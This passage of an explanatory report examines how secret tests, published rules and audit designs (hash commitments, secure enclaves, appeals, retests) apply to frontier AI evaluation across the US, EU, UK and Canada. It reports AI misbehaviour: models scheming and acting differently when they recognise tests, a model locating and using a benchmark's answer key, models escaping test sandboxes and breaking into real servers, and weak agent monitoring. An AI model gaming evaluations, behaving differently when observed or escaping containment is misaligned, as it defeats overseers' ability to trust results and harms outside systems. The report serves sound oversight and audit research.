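The best published evidence that recognition changes behaviour comes from OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception. They trained models to scheme less, and covert behaviour in tests fell. But it rose again when they suppressed the models' reasoning about being in a test, and fell when they introduced such reasoning. Recognition therefore accounted for at least part of the improvement, though the experiment didn't measure behaviour in deployment.

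A model can also behave differently in tests than in ordinary use without recognising the test. AISI found that sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, differed by 24 percentage points depending on whether the user phrased their message as a question.

*The Evaluation Differential* reanalyses published reports without new measurements, and none of its cases has a reliable figure for P<sub>D</sub>. Someone has to decide what counts as ordinary use, and a developer could choose settings that make the gap look small. Vishwarupe and colleagues want independent auditors to be able to dispute that choice. They say the gap can't be determined for tasks that exist only as tests.

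### Keeping some probes secret

Vishwarupe and colleagues propose an audit procedure called TRACE, which starts from a specific safety claim. The auditor builds test-like and deployment-like versions of the same tasks, and independent people try to tell them apart. If they can't, that is only weak evidence that the model can't, because it may detect features that people miss. The auditor then runs both versions, removes suspected giveaways one at a time to see which matter, and narrows the claim to what the results support.

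TRACE is public, but to stop developers from training on the probes, Vishwarupe and colleagues propose withholding some of them, releasing details in stages and changing the probes over time. They accept that this reduces transparency somewhat and gives only partial protection.

Keeping probes secret doesn't stop the model from recognising a test, so the auditor also has to make the test realistic. A published method for replaying real users' tasks can produce a more realistic test than a new, secret scenario that is badly disguised.

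### Do published tests teach models to recognise them?

Test descriptions that end up in training data could help models recognise tests. In March 2026 Anthropic described how Claude Opus 4.6 behaved on BrowseComp, a benchmark of difficult web searches. The model noticed that the questions were unusually specific, guessed that it was taking BrowseComp, found the answer key and used it. It could name the benchmark only because it had read about it in training or while searching the web. OpenAI's probes of SWE-bench Verified showed that published tasks do reach training data.

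The internal signals are weak evidence for the same conclusion, because Anthropic found that they showed test recognition more often on the well-known SWE-bench Verified than on the destructive-coding test. But the two tests also have different tasks, so publicity may not explain the difference.

Other evidence suggests that models can recognise a test without having read about that particular test. AISI generated its 100 hacking scenarios with an automated pipeline, so models are unlikely to have memorised them, yet several models often identified the scenarios' purpose. They may still have learned the general pattern from published accounts of similar tests. Training can also make models more aware that they are being tested, even if nothing is published, as it did when OpenAI trained its models to scheme less. The agent that identified AISI did so from inside its sandbox.

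Familiarity with a test does not always make a model behave better. In the insider-trading scenario that Libert and Henselmans studied, some models broke the law more often in the published version than in much shorter ones.

Published details can help a model identify a specific benchmark, but none of these results isolates the effect of those details on recognising tests in general. Secrecy would probably slow models in learning to recognise tests but not stop them, because they can also pick up clues from the test itself.

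Publishing the rule is less risky than publishing the scenarios. Reading that it must not attack outsiders doesn't help a model tell which situations are tests. Anthropic's public constitution for Claude even includes the rule "Behaving consistently, whether or not you think you're being tested or observed", which an auditor can check only by comparing how the model behaves when it thinks it is being tested and when it doesn't.

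## Who is told the criteria under the rules now in force

The US government won't publish the rules of its main review of frontier models, although publishing a rule does little to help a model recognise a test. Some of the largest AI companies have seen the rules. The European Union's rules are public law, but the officials who test a model can keep their questions secret. Britain's AI Security Institute tests models by agreement with their developers, and Canada has published advice for evaluators.

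### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed the White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* on 2 June 2026. The order gave three departments 60 days to build "a classified benchmarking process" for measuring the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models. The three are the Treasury, the Department of War (through the National Security Agency, or NSA) and the Department of Homeland Security (through its cybersecurity agency, CISA). They also set the threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA then decides whether a particular model is above that threshold, according to Nolan's (2026) Fortune article, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*.

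The benchmark measures only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but is mediocre at hacking might fall below the threshold.

The order also called for a voluntary framework for reviewing models before release. A developer discusses with officials whether its model is covered. If it is, the developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. LaCasse's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI, cybersecurity* reports that an earlier draft had allowed 90 days. The final order states that it does not authorise a mandatory licence for new models.

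A company might still hesitate to refuse. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend worldwide access to the models Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic had ninety minutes to comply, according to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), which a non-profit filed in a lawsuit over the framework. The department lifted the controls on 30 June.

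VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the NSA also examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, and that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models". He doesn't name the models or the criteria they failed, and he compares the arrangement to a secret regulatory regime.

### What the companies know

Officials finished the framework by the 1 August deadline. The order had classified the benchmark and the threshold but not the framework, so policymakers expected to see the framework. But a White House official told reporters that its unclassified status "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone", according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026).

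On 4 August the White House went through the framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies, which agreed to it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had already reviewed a draft, according to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

People briefed on the meetings described some of the framework's contents to reporters. It covers models that are closed-source (the developer doesn't let others download them), have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. But Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the framework doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". Companies that have read the rule may still not know whether it applies to them.

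They may know even less about the benchmark. The government shares the threshold with developers and researchers only "as appropriate", and it hasn't said whether any company has received it. The Next Web probably exaggerates when it says nobody outside the NSA can see the benchmark, since the order gives other agencies a part in building it, but there is no public sign that the companies have seen the test items. A developer that hasn't seen the benchmark can still run its model on public hacking tests such as Cybench, but it can't work out from the score where the model would fall on the government's scale.

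The terms of the review could also help keep the items secret. During the 30 days, officials would store the model in a high-security environment with detailed logs, and the developer's employees would have limited access to it. Because the government would control the machines, the developer couldn't record the test prompts.

Companies outside the meetings know even less. Suppose two developers finish similar models on 1 March, plan to release them on 1 April and are willing to accept a full 30-day review. One has been told the threshold, so it submits its model on 2 March and releases it on time. The other learns only on 25 March that its model is covered, so it can't release it until 24 April. The second developer releases its model more than three weeks late because it didn't know the threshold, although the two models are equally dangerous.

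The framework excludes open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. This spares their developers a review, but smaller developers told Nolan they worried that customers might prefer closed models that appear to have government approval. The framework also leaves out the Chinese open-weight models that worry Washington most.

Anti-doping does almost the reverse, because anyone can read WADA's Prohibited List. In AI safety evaluations, the companies under review can read the rule, but the public and many of their competitors can't. WADA also publishes the pass mark for drugs that have a decision limit, while the pass mark in an AI evaluation may be secret even from the company being tested.

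### The attempt to obtain the framework

On 7 August Protect Democracy, a non-profit that campaigns against authoritarian government, used the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) to ask four federal agencies for the framework, the terms of participation, the names of the participants and the legal authority for the review. It sued on 1 September. It isn't seeking the classified benchmark or threshold, so the test items and the pass mark would stay secret even if it won in full.

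Protect Democracy argued that Congress can't oversee a programme whose terms it hasn't seen, and that a company excluded from early access can't find out why. It also pointed to an incident in July, when OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI and two independent evaluators published long reports about the incident on the same day in August. Other evaluators could learn from those reports how the safeguards had failed, but couldn't find out whether the government's review tests for that kind of failure.

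The White House science office responded first, with 132 pages. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reports that nearly everything of interest was redacted. On 15 September the two sides told the court that they had narrowed the request to four categories of documents. The government then declined to produce the key documents despite an agreement reached that month, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

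On 30 October, the Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates federal cybersecurity policy, sent a letter refusing the request and withholding all 30 records in full. An index sent with the letter describes each record without revealing its contents, and Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarises the entries.

| Withheld records | Pages | Grounds |
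|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", 31 July 2026 | 7 | National security, a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information, internal deliberation |
| Draft executive order discussing legal authority, 24 May 2026 | 7 | Internal deliberation and legal advice |
| 28 messages telling AI companies which trusted partners could have early access, 25 June to 17 September 2026 | 46 | National security, the 2015 law, confidential business information |

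According to the letter, disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security". That claim is hard to reconcile with what the official said in August, because FOIA's national security exemption covers only properly classified information. Officials may have classified some or all of the framework after the August briefing, or the official may have been speaking imprecisely. A judge could read the seven pages in private and decide whether the exemption applies.

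Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the government's grounds as of 6 November. The earliest message about trusted partners in the index dates from five weeks before the framework was finished, so officials were deciding who could have early access before they had settled the written terms.

### The case for secrecy

The government has a good reason to hide the benchmark's contents. A detailed set of hacking tasks would help attackers measure and improve their own systems, as Campus Technology points out.

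The results can be sensitive too. Over the summer, Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google told the NSA and CAISI that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. They kept this quiet for months, and intelligence officials feared that China might steal the work, according to VandeHei. The NSA then publicly warned organisations to upgrade their encryption and issued specific guidance on how to do so. Publishing the early findings in full could have helped attackers before anyone started to prepare.

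Both arguments concern test items and results. Neither explains why a company outside the review can't read the definition of a covered model or learn how officials choose the partners who get early access. The government's other grounds, such as protecting internal deliberation and customer lists, are ordinary reasons for withholding documents and have little to do with whether a developer could cheat.

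The news site Semafor offers a different defence. It accepts that the public would not trust secret safety tests for medicines or cars, but argues that the government has little to hide yet because nobody knows how to certify an AI model as safe, a situation it compares to aviation in the 1920s. On this view, the real purpose of the review is to give the government a head start on new cyber capabilities, which it would want to keep private anyway.

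The framework's length and undefined terms fit that account, since seven pages can't contain much of a testing standard. But if it contains so little, publishing it would do little harm. The review also has consequences, even if the science behind it is immature. Officials have chosen who gets early access, and if VandeHei is right, they have stopped or delayed some models.

### The objections

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, accepts that officials should withhold details that could help an attacker, but it wants targeted restrictions instead of secrecy about the whole process. It sees no reason to hide the definition of a covered model or the criteria for judging one. An evaluation is supposed to give outsiders a second opinion on a developer's safety claims. If nobody can check that opinion, people may suspect that the decision to approve or reject a model depended on whether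 its developer had friends or enemies in the White House. Cato also asks whether a company that made a false safety claim would still be liable for the damage if the government had approved the model.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects more narrowly that the NSA's director both helps to set the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch a mistake. The Federation would keep the benchmark classified and have outside assessors with security clearances check it. It also wants published criteria for becoming a trusted partner. None are public now, so no organisation can be sure it qualifies.

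This resembles the problem in Andrus Veerpalu's case, in which the sports tribunal accepted that WADA could withhold its test kits but not the evidence for its limits. Veerpalu at least knew the limits and could take his case to a panel that questioned the scientists. The published order gives no comparable right to a developer that the NSA judges to be above a classified threshold.

In September more than 25 organisations from the left and the right asked the White House to publish the framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which campaigns for AI safety rules, and the Center for Democracy and Technology led the group, according to Stan's *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (2026). ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) concedes that there may be legitimate reasons to withhold some portions. The critics therefore largely agree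 with the government that test items can be kept secret, but they want the rule published.

The United States has also become less open about results. In June the administration reportedly told the Commerce Department body that evaluates advanced AI to stop publishing reports on leading models' capabilities (Hsiao, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*, 2026). Anthropic and OpenAI had earlier agreed to let government scientists test their models before and after release, but those agreements didn't provide for public transparency (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

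### What the European Union must tell a company

The EU's AI Act covers general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. Its strictest duties apply to those with "systemic risk". Under Article 51, the law presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). The Commission, the EU's executive, must publish a list of models with systemic risk.

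A developer can check in advance whether its model will be covered. A common rule of thumb is

C ≈ 6ND,

where C is the number of operations, N the number of parameters (the adjustable values in the model) and D the number of tokens in the training data. A model with 200 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens needs about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, so it is over the line. With 100 billion parameters, it would need about 6 × 10²⁴ and fall below it.

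A company could exploit a public threshold by stopping just short of it. The Act addresses this by letting the Commission designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk on other published criteria, such as its capabilities and number of users. A company whose model is above the threshold may also argue that it is an exception. The amount of computing is only a rough guide to danger. The American benchmark, which tests what a model can do, may well identify models that are dangerous at hacking more accurately, but outsiders can't check whether it does.

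The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. Under Article 92, its AI Office can evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, or when a company's documents aren't enough to show that the company is complying. The Office can use independent experts and demand access to the model through the company's usual interface or by other means, including source code.

The request for access must state its legal basis, its purpose, the reasons for it, the deadline and the fines for refusing. Officials may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the company about its own tests and safeguards. Article 92 doesn't require officials to give the company the test items or the scoring rubric beforehand.

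If the evaluation raises a serious and well-supported concern, the Commission can ask the company to reduce the risk. It can also restrict the model's sale or have it withdrawn from the market. The Act gives companies the procedural rights in an older EU regulation on product safety checks. Under that regulation, officials must state the exact grounds for a measure and normally give the company at least ten working days to respond before they take it. In an emergency, they can act immediately and hear the company afterwards.

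Fines for breaking the rules can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and let it reply. The company can challenge the fine in the EU's Court of Justice, which can cancel, reduce or increase it.

A company challenging the pass mark, as Veerpalu did, would need to see how officials had set it. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights gives people access to their own files, subject to legitimate confidentiality. The Act protects confidential information that officials obtain, including trade secrets. It doesn't settle how much of a secret test a company can see after failing it, so the courts may have to decide.

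The company being tested may also have written some of the criteria for passing. Developers that sign the EU's voluntary Code of Practice define their own measurable levels of risk, explain which ones they consider acceptable, and report to the AI Office. They know these criteria because they chose them, but they could choose lenient ones, so the value of the arrangement depends on how hard the AI Office questions their choices.

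Anyone can read the rules and the coverage threshold, but they don't give the public a right to see an evaluation. The Act doesn't oblige the Commission to publish the questions it asked or the scores a model received.

### British practice

The UK's AISI is a government body but not a regulator. Developers give it access voluntarily, and it doesn't certify models as safe. In a February 2024 statement of its approach, it said it would keep the details of its methods confidential to prevent manipulation and publish only a selection of its results. When it released its first results that May, it called the five models Red, Purple, Green, Blue and Yellow.

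AISI has since become more open about results. Its 2026 study of simulated hacking challenges named all eight models, gave their results and explained the scoring criterion it had hidden from them. AISI could reveal the criterion afterwards because it had wanted to hide it from the models only while they worked. The disadvantage is that developers can now train future models on similar scenarios.

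AISI also gives away Inspect, the software it uses to run evaluations. A developer can use it to learn how a test works without seeing the private tasks, and other researchers can look for faults in the software.

AISI does not issue a verdict, so a developer that disagrees with its findings has less to lose, and less need to appeal, than one whose model a regulator could withdraw. But the public has to rely on AISI to decide which results to release.

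### Canada's advice to evaluators

The most detailed public guidance on what to disclose is non-binding advice from Canada's industry department, ISED. It is part of a series by members of an international network of government evaluators. The EU's AI Office and institutes in France and Singapore also contributed to the series.

ISED's starting point is that evaluators should be as open as possible. At a minimum, they should explain what a test is for and how it works, and state which model version and settings they tested. They should also report the test's limitations and any conflicts of interest. The more harm a system could do, the more disclosure ISED expects.

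It also calls for evaluators to disclose how they score answers, including the instructions given to any human graders and the version and prompt of any language model used as a grader. This would let outsiders find a bad rubric, such as one that counts a crashed server as a successful hack, without seeing the tasks.

ISED's exception for dangerous information can also cover parts of the scoring method or the protocol. ISED suggests using withheld questions as a control, much as AILuminate does with its confidential prompts. If a model scores 90% on a benchmark's public questions and 70% on equally difficult private ones, the 70% is the better estimate of its ability. ISED thinks impartial outside bodies, including members of its network, are well suited to keeping the private questions.

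ISED explains how to report a score and its uncertainty, but it doesn't discuss who should set the pass mark or who should know it. This gap matters for audits, and the American and European systems differ most on these two points.

Under ISED's advice, the US government could keep its hacking tasks classified and still publish the benchmark's purpose, a description of how officials built and checked it, and the definition of a covered model.

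The table compares what the three governments tell the company under review with what they tell everyone else. "No duty" means the AI Act doesn't require officials to disclose that layer, though they may choose to.

| Layer | US: companies in the review | US: everyone else | EU: company | EU: public | UK: company | UK: public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | Yes, with key terms undefined | Only the order | Yes | Yes | Hazard areas | Hazard areas |
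| Method | Unclear | No | Purpose and reasons for the test | General powers only | In part | In part |
| Test items | Unclear | No | No duty | No duty | Mostly no | Mostly no |
| Scoring criteria | Threshold "as appropriate" | No | Coverage threshold, and grounds for any penalty | Coverage threshold | In part | In part |
| Timing and selection | Yes | Only the 30-day limit | Yes | No duty | Yes | Mostly no |
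| Results | At least whether the model is covered | No | Yes, before any fine | No duty | Yes | A selection |

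## How an audit could combine secret items with published rules

Critics of the American review want the government to publish its rules, but most accept that it may keep its test items secret. Researchers have worked out many of the parts of an audit with public rules and secret items, although no published audit of a frontier AI system combines them all.

In this example, a developer wants to release a model in two months, and an outside auditor has to judge only whether the model helps unskilled people break into company networks. The table lists the steps of the audit and how far anyone has tried each one.

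| Step | Status |
|---|---|
| Publish the rule, the test design and the pass mark, but hide the items | Common in school exams and other fields, partly done in AI |
| Lock the secret marking guide before the test | Standard technique in cryptography, only a proposal for audits |
| Run the test so that neither side sees the other's secrets | Piloted in 2026 on one of Google's smaller models |
| Show the raw evidence to independent reviewers | Partly done, on terms that the developer agreed to |
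| Let the developer appeal and take a fresh set of items | Only proposed |
| Retire used items and publish them | Some benchmarks rotate items, few publish them afterwards |
| Keep the model and its logs for retesting | One developer has searched its old logs, retesting stored weights is a proposal |

### What the auditor publishes

In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues propose hiding a test's content and publishing its design. The content is the questions, the answer keys and the formula that turns marks into a score. The design is what the test is meant to measure, along with the studies that check whether it does.

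The SAT, an American college admissions exam, already works roughly like this. The College Board keeps the live questions secret but publishes the test's specifications and studies of how well scores predict college grades. NIST, the US standards institute, tests face recognition software on images vendors never see, and often keeps the images secret afterwards. It publishes the error rates, including differences between demographic groups.

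Truong and colleagues point out that AI tests need tighter secrecy than exams, because a pupil forgets most of the questions while a developer's servers can store all of them.

Their proposal is inconsistent about scoring. They list the scoring criteria among the things that must be public, but elsewhere they want to hide the scoring thresholds. An auditor can avoid this inconsistency by separating the general rubric from the answer key for each item. The general rubric might count an answer as unsafe if it gives an unskilled user a working step towards a break-in. The auditor can publish this rubric without revealing any questions. The key for an item may contain the working step, so the auditor has good reason to hide it.

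Our auditor has written 2,000 requests for help. It announces that it will draw 400 at random and pass the model if no more than 12 of the answers are unsafe. It also publishes the chances of error, assuming the answers are marked accurately. A model that answers unsafely 5% of the time has a 3.6% chance of passing, and one that does so 2% of the time has a 6.2% chance of failing. Anyone who thinks either chance is too high can object before the test.

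A developer that knows the pass mark may stop improving its model once its own tests show a rate safely below 3%. The auditor therefore has to set the mark at a level it would accept from every model.

### How a hash fixes the marking guide

The developer can't see the item keys, so it may worry that the auditor will change them after reading the answers, perhaps to help a company the auditor favors. The auditor can rule this out with a hash function, which turns any text into a short code. Changing one comma produces a completely different code, and with a sound hash function nobody can feasibly find two texts with the same code.

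Before the test, the auditor publishes

c = H(n, r),

where r is the key, n is a long random number and H is the hash function. After the test it reveals n and r, and anyone can recompute c. If the codes match, the key hasn't changed. The random number prevents guessing. Without it, the developer could hash every likely text until one matched, which would be easy for something as short as a pass mark.

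The auditor can hash each item and its key separately and publish all 2,000 codes. It can then reveal the items it used and keep the rest secret.

The two sides can also select the items jointly at random, so that the auditor can't pick the 400 hardest. The auditor chooses a random number a and publishes its hash, the developer replies with a random number b, and a program uses a + b to select the items. Neither side can steer the selection, because the auditor fixes a before seeing b and the developer chooses b without knowing a.

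A hash can show that the key hasn't changed, but somebody still has to read the key to judge whether it is good. If the key accepts only tongs, as in the kitchen example, the hash proves only that it accepted only tongs from the start.

### Running the test without revealing the questions or the model

To stop the developer from recording the questions, the auditor could ask for the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) and run the model on its own computers. But anyone who has the weights can run or steal the model. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) write in *Double Blind Evals* that they know of no case in which a company handed over a frontier model's weights unprotected to keep a benchmark secret.

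One proposal is to run the test in a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer whose chips encrypt everything in memory so that even the computer's owner can't read it. The procedure has five steps.

1. One party rents a machine with an enclave. This gives it a single privilege, which is that it can switch the machine off.
2. As the machine starts, the chip hashes each layer of software and signs the result with a key derived from secrets that the manufacturer built in. Both parties check that the hashes match the software they agreed to use.
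3. The developer uploads the weights and the auditor uploads the questions, both over encrypted connections.
4. Each party inspects the other's code. Either may black out sections, as long as a program confirms that the hidden sections use only approved operations that can't send data out.
5. When both have approved, the enclave runs the test and sends the result to whichever party they agreed should have it. They then shut it down.

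Trask and colleagues tried this with Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and prompts from AILuminate's reserve set, which no model had ever processed. The enclave ran on Google's cloud and used an NVIDIA graphics chip. Staff from AVERI, a non-profit auditing institute, decrypted and scored the answers. Singapore's AI safety institute also took part, with its own private prompts about harmful content. The paper gives no scores, so the pilot provides evidence that the arrangement works but none about the model's safety. An earlier trial in 2024, between the British institute and Anthropic, used only the old model GPT-2 and five rows of data.

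Trask and colleagues cite an estimate from NVIDIA, rather than their own measurements, that the encryption adds less than 5% to the computing work. They found legal agreements and code review a bigger obstacle.

The auditor still has to trust the chip manufacturer and the cloud company not to collude, and trust that nobody has extracted the chip's secrets. In the pilot, Google owned both the model and the cloud, and its services signed and verified the report on what the enclave was running. AVERI also accepted that it couldn't inspect everything, because Gemini depends on in-house code that the team couldn't replace with open software in time. About half of the paper's authors work at Google. An auditor that didn't trust Google would have gained much less protection than "double-blind" suggests. A cloud run by another company and an independent verification service would help.

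The largest models have to run on many machines at once, which the pilot didn't attempt. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) notes that all the parties also have to be online at the same time. The enclave hides the questions only from the developer, so the model still reads them and may recognise that it is being tested.

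### Checking that the developer sent the right model

The developer chose which weights to upload. The enclave can record a hash of those weights, and the auditor could later compare it with the hash of the released model if the developer gave permission. But a developer can also change a model's behaviour without changing its weights, by loosening a filter or giving the model a new tool.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a general weakness of testing one model at a time. A company has many models, including internal ones with broader permissions than the public product. An audit can be right about the best-behaved model and miss a more dangerous one. It can also go out of date within days if the company changes the system around the model.

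They therefore want auditors to examine the whole company, including its computing hardware and how it makes safety decisions. Their January 2026 proposal has four levels of assurance.

| Level | Typical length | What the auditor can examine | Feasible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | A few weeks | Several versions of one system, plus some internal information | Yes, the best of current practice |
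| 2, moderate | Months | Some of the model's internal workings, unredacted safety documents, interviews with staff | A near-term goal for leading companies |
| 3, high | Several years | The model's full internal workings, and any area of concern | Not yet |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Everything needed to detect active deception | Not yet |

Audits at the first two levels may catch a company's honest mistakes but are less likely to catch deliberate deception, so a developer that sent the auditor a specially prepared model might go undetected today. Even our imagined audit, which is at level 1, takes longer than some real evaluations. Apollo Research and the UK's AISI had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to Charnock and colleagues.

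Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors set their own criteria instead of confirming the ones a company prefers, and protect those criteria against gaming. Auditors would state the assumptions each finding depends on, and the finding would lapse when those assumptions stopped being true. Another body would audit the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation.

### A failed test and an appeal

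Our auditor's graders mark 15 of the 400 answers unsafe, three more than the limit. The developer disputes the result, so the auditor hands the questions, answers, keys and grading records to an independent panel, whose members agree to keep the items secret.

The panel first asks how often the graders are wrong. If they mark 1% of safe answers as unsafe, a model that gives unsafe answers 2% of the time will score nearly 3% on average, and its chance of failing will rise from 6% to about 40%. The tribunal in Veerpalu's case couldn't get this sort of evidence.

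The panel then rereads the 15 failed answers and decides that four were harmless. Rereading only the failures would favour the developer, because it can only lower the count. So the panel also rereads 100 of the 385 answers that the graders had passed and finds one unsafe, which suggests about four in the whole group. The two kinds of error roughly cancel out, so the failing result stands.

The developer can now ask for a retest on 400 fresh items. If the new result simply replaced the old one, a model with a true rate of 5% would get two attempts, and its chance of passing would rise from 3.6% to 7%. With ten attempts, it would be 30%.

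Counting both sets together is fairer. If the limit is 24 unsafe answers in 800, the model with a 5% rate has at most a 3.9% chance of passing at either stage, and the model with a 2% rate has about a 1% chance of failing both. Our developer's model gives eight unsafe answers to the new items, for a total of 23 in 800, so it passes.

Brundage and colleagues would give companies a structured chance to correct factual errors while preventing them from influencing the conclusions, but they don't go as far as proposing a retest. A retest would complement their proposal, since EU law lets a company reply before it is fined, and a retest would give it evidence for that reply.

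### What METR's reviewers saw

The closest thing to such a panel so far is METR's review of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), in which the company argued that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment. Anthropic kept some passages out of the public version, including specific weaknesses in the monitoring of its AI agents, which it didn't want to reach search engines or training data. METR's reviewers read the internal version.

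In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough, not because the safeguards or the alignment training were good. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that weren't public, they thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

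The hidden examples lowered METR's opinion of the monitoring, so someone who read only the public version would have rated the monitoring more highly than METR did. METR could still tell readers this without teaching anyone how to evade the monitors. An auditor can likewise keep test items secret and report whether they raised or lowered its assessment.

The terms of the review were weak. Jurkovic and colleagues relied entirely on the internal report, and Anthropic could have redacted or vetoed their review. It did neither, and their conclusions didn't change after they received its comments. But a veto matters even when a company doesn't use it, because readers can't tell whether there are other reviews they never saw.

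An earlier review dealt better with one part of this problem by letting readers see what a company changed after receiving criticism. When Anthropic revised its report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) published reviews of both versions and an appendix on how they differed. METR disagreed mainly about the alignment tests, which it thought evaluation awareness might have weakened. It also said it would have been less confident that the risk was very low if the public hadn't already used the model for weeks without a major incident, which is evidence an audit before release wouldn't have.

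Anthropic has since given METR more access. In October it began letting six METR staff use its internal tools almost as freely as its own risk team does, and it cannot veto publication of their analysis, according to the Japanese news article *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026). For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, Anthropic could still redact confidential information, but METR could disclose whether it had done so and whether the findings depended on the redacted information.

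The November review also shows why the evidence behind a pass mark matters. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The public report had said that AI was speeding up the company's research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the central estimate in the private version was just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators. The public wording was accurate, but readers couldn't tell from it how close the estimate was to two.

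### Who holds the secret items

Private tests create a conflict of interest, because outsiders have to trust whoever holds the items. The best-known dispute is over FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems that the research group Epoch AI introduced in November 2024. Epoch kept most of the problems private so models couldn't train on them.

OpenAI had paid for the work and had access to most of the problems and solutions. Epoch disclosed the funding only in December, when OpenAI announced a record score on the benchmark, and some of the mathematicians who had written problems said they hadn't known. Epoch said its contract had prevented earlier disclosure, and admitted it should have pushed harder for openness. It said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems, and it planned another set whose solutions OpenAI wouldn't receive.

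Nobody has shown that OpenAI broke the agreement, but its competitors had to trust that it hadn't. Only OpenAI had access to the items, although they were meant to test its competitors too.

Truong and colleagues raise a similar objection to Scale AI, which runs private leaderboards and also sells training data to AI developers. Even if no test item leaks, the data it sells may resemble its tests.

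Independence is also a problem for METR. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR is too small and has no authority over Anthropic that the company can't take back. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. An accountant with comparable ties might have to give up the job. These are good reasons to want more than one auditor, although METR did publish findings that were awkward for Anthropic.

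Brundage and colleagues would require auditors to disclose their financial relationships and to wait before moving between auditing and industry. Standard contracts would make it harder for companies to shop for a lenient auditor. The group also wants new ways of paying auditors, so that they depend less on the companies they judge.

Another safeguard is to split the items between two institutions with different funders. Suppose a model gives 4 unsafe answers to 200 items from one institution and 16 to 200 equally difficult items from the other. Chance alone would produce a gap that large only about 1% of the time, so the panel would have reason to look for a leak. The comparison wouldn't work if both institutions had leaked their items, and it is hard to make two sets equally difficult.

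### Retiring the items and keeping the model

After the appeal, our auditor retires the 800 items it has used. It publishes the questions but shows the more dangerous answer keys only to vetted researchers. They can check each item against its hash and look for faults that the panel missed. But publication lets developers train on the questions and on the types of scenario they represent.

Replacing items takes a lot of work. If three developers each submit four models a year and every audit uses up 400 items, the auditor has to write 4,800 a year, not counting appeals. If an enclave keeps the items hidden from the developers, the auditor could use the same 400 for all three in one quarter before retiring them, and would need only 1,600 a year.

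Truong and colleagues describe how Scale AI tries to limit exposure of its prompts by excluding models that may have seen them in earlier tests.

The developer also stores an encrypted copy of the weights, and the auditor keeps the hash. Six months later, researchers discover that users can get help with a break-in by spreading the request over 20 harmless-looking messages. The auditor retests the stored model with this method and finds that 15% of its answers are unsafe. The model was just as vulnerable on the day it passed. Retests of stored Olympic urine samples have similarly revealed doping that the original tests missed. Charnock and colleagues give another reason to preserve access to old models: other evaluators can't replicate a result if the developer has replaced the model.

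Searching old logs is already practical. In July 2026 Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests and found three incidents in which its models had broken into real systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search missed some transcripts. Staff noticed the gap in August while collecting material for METR, and found a fourth incident from January. The company then searched roughly 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

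The fourth incident would have stayed hidden if Anthropic had kept only the test scores. It was also discovered because an outside reviewer was about to receive the files. But Anthropic chose what to search and used its own model, so an auditor would want to repeat at least part of the search with different tools.

### Where the comparison with sport breaks down

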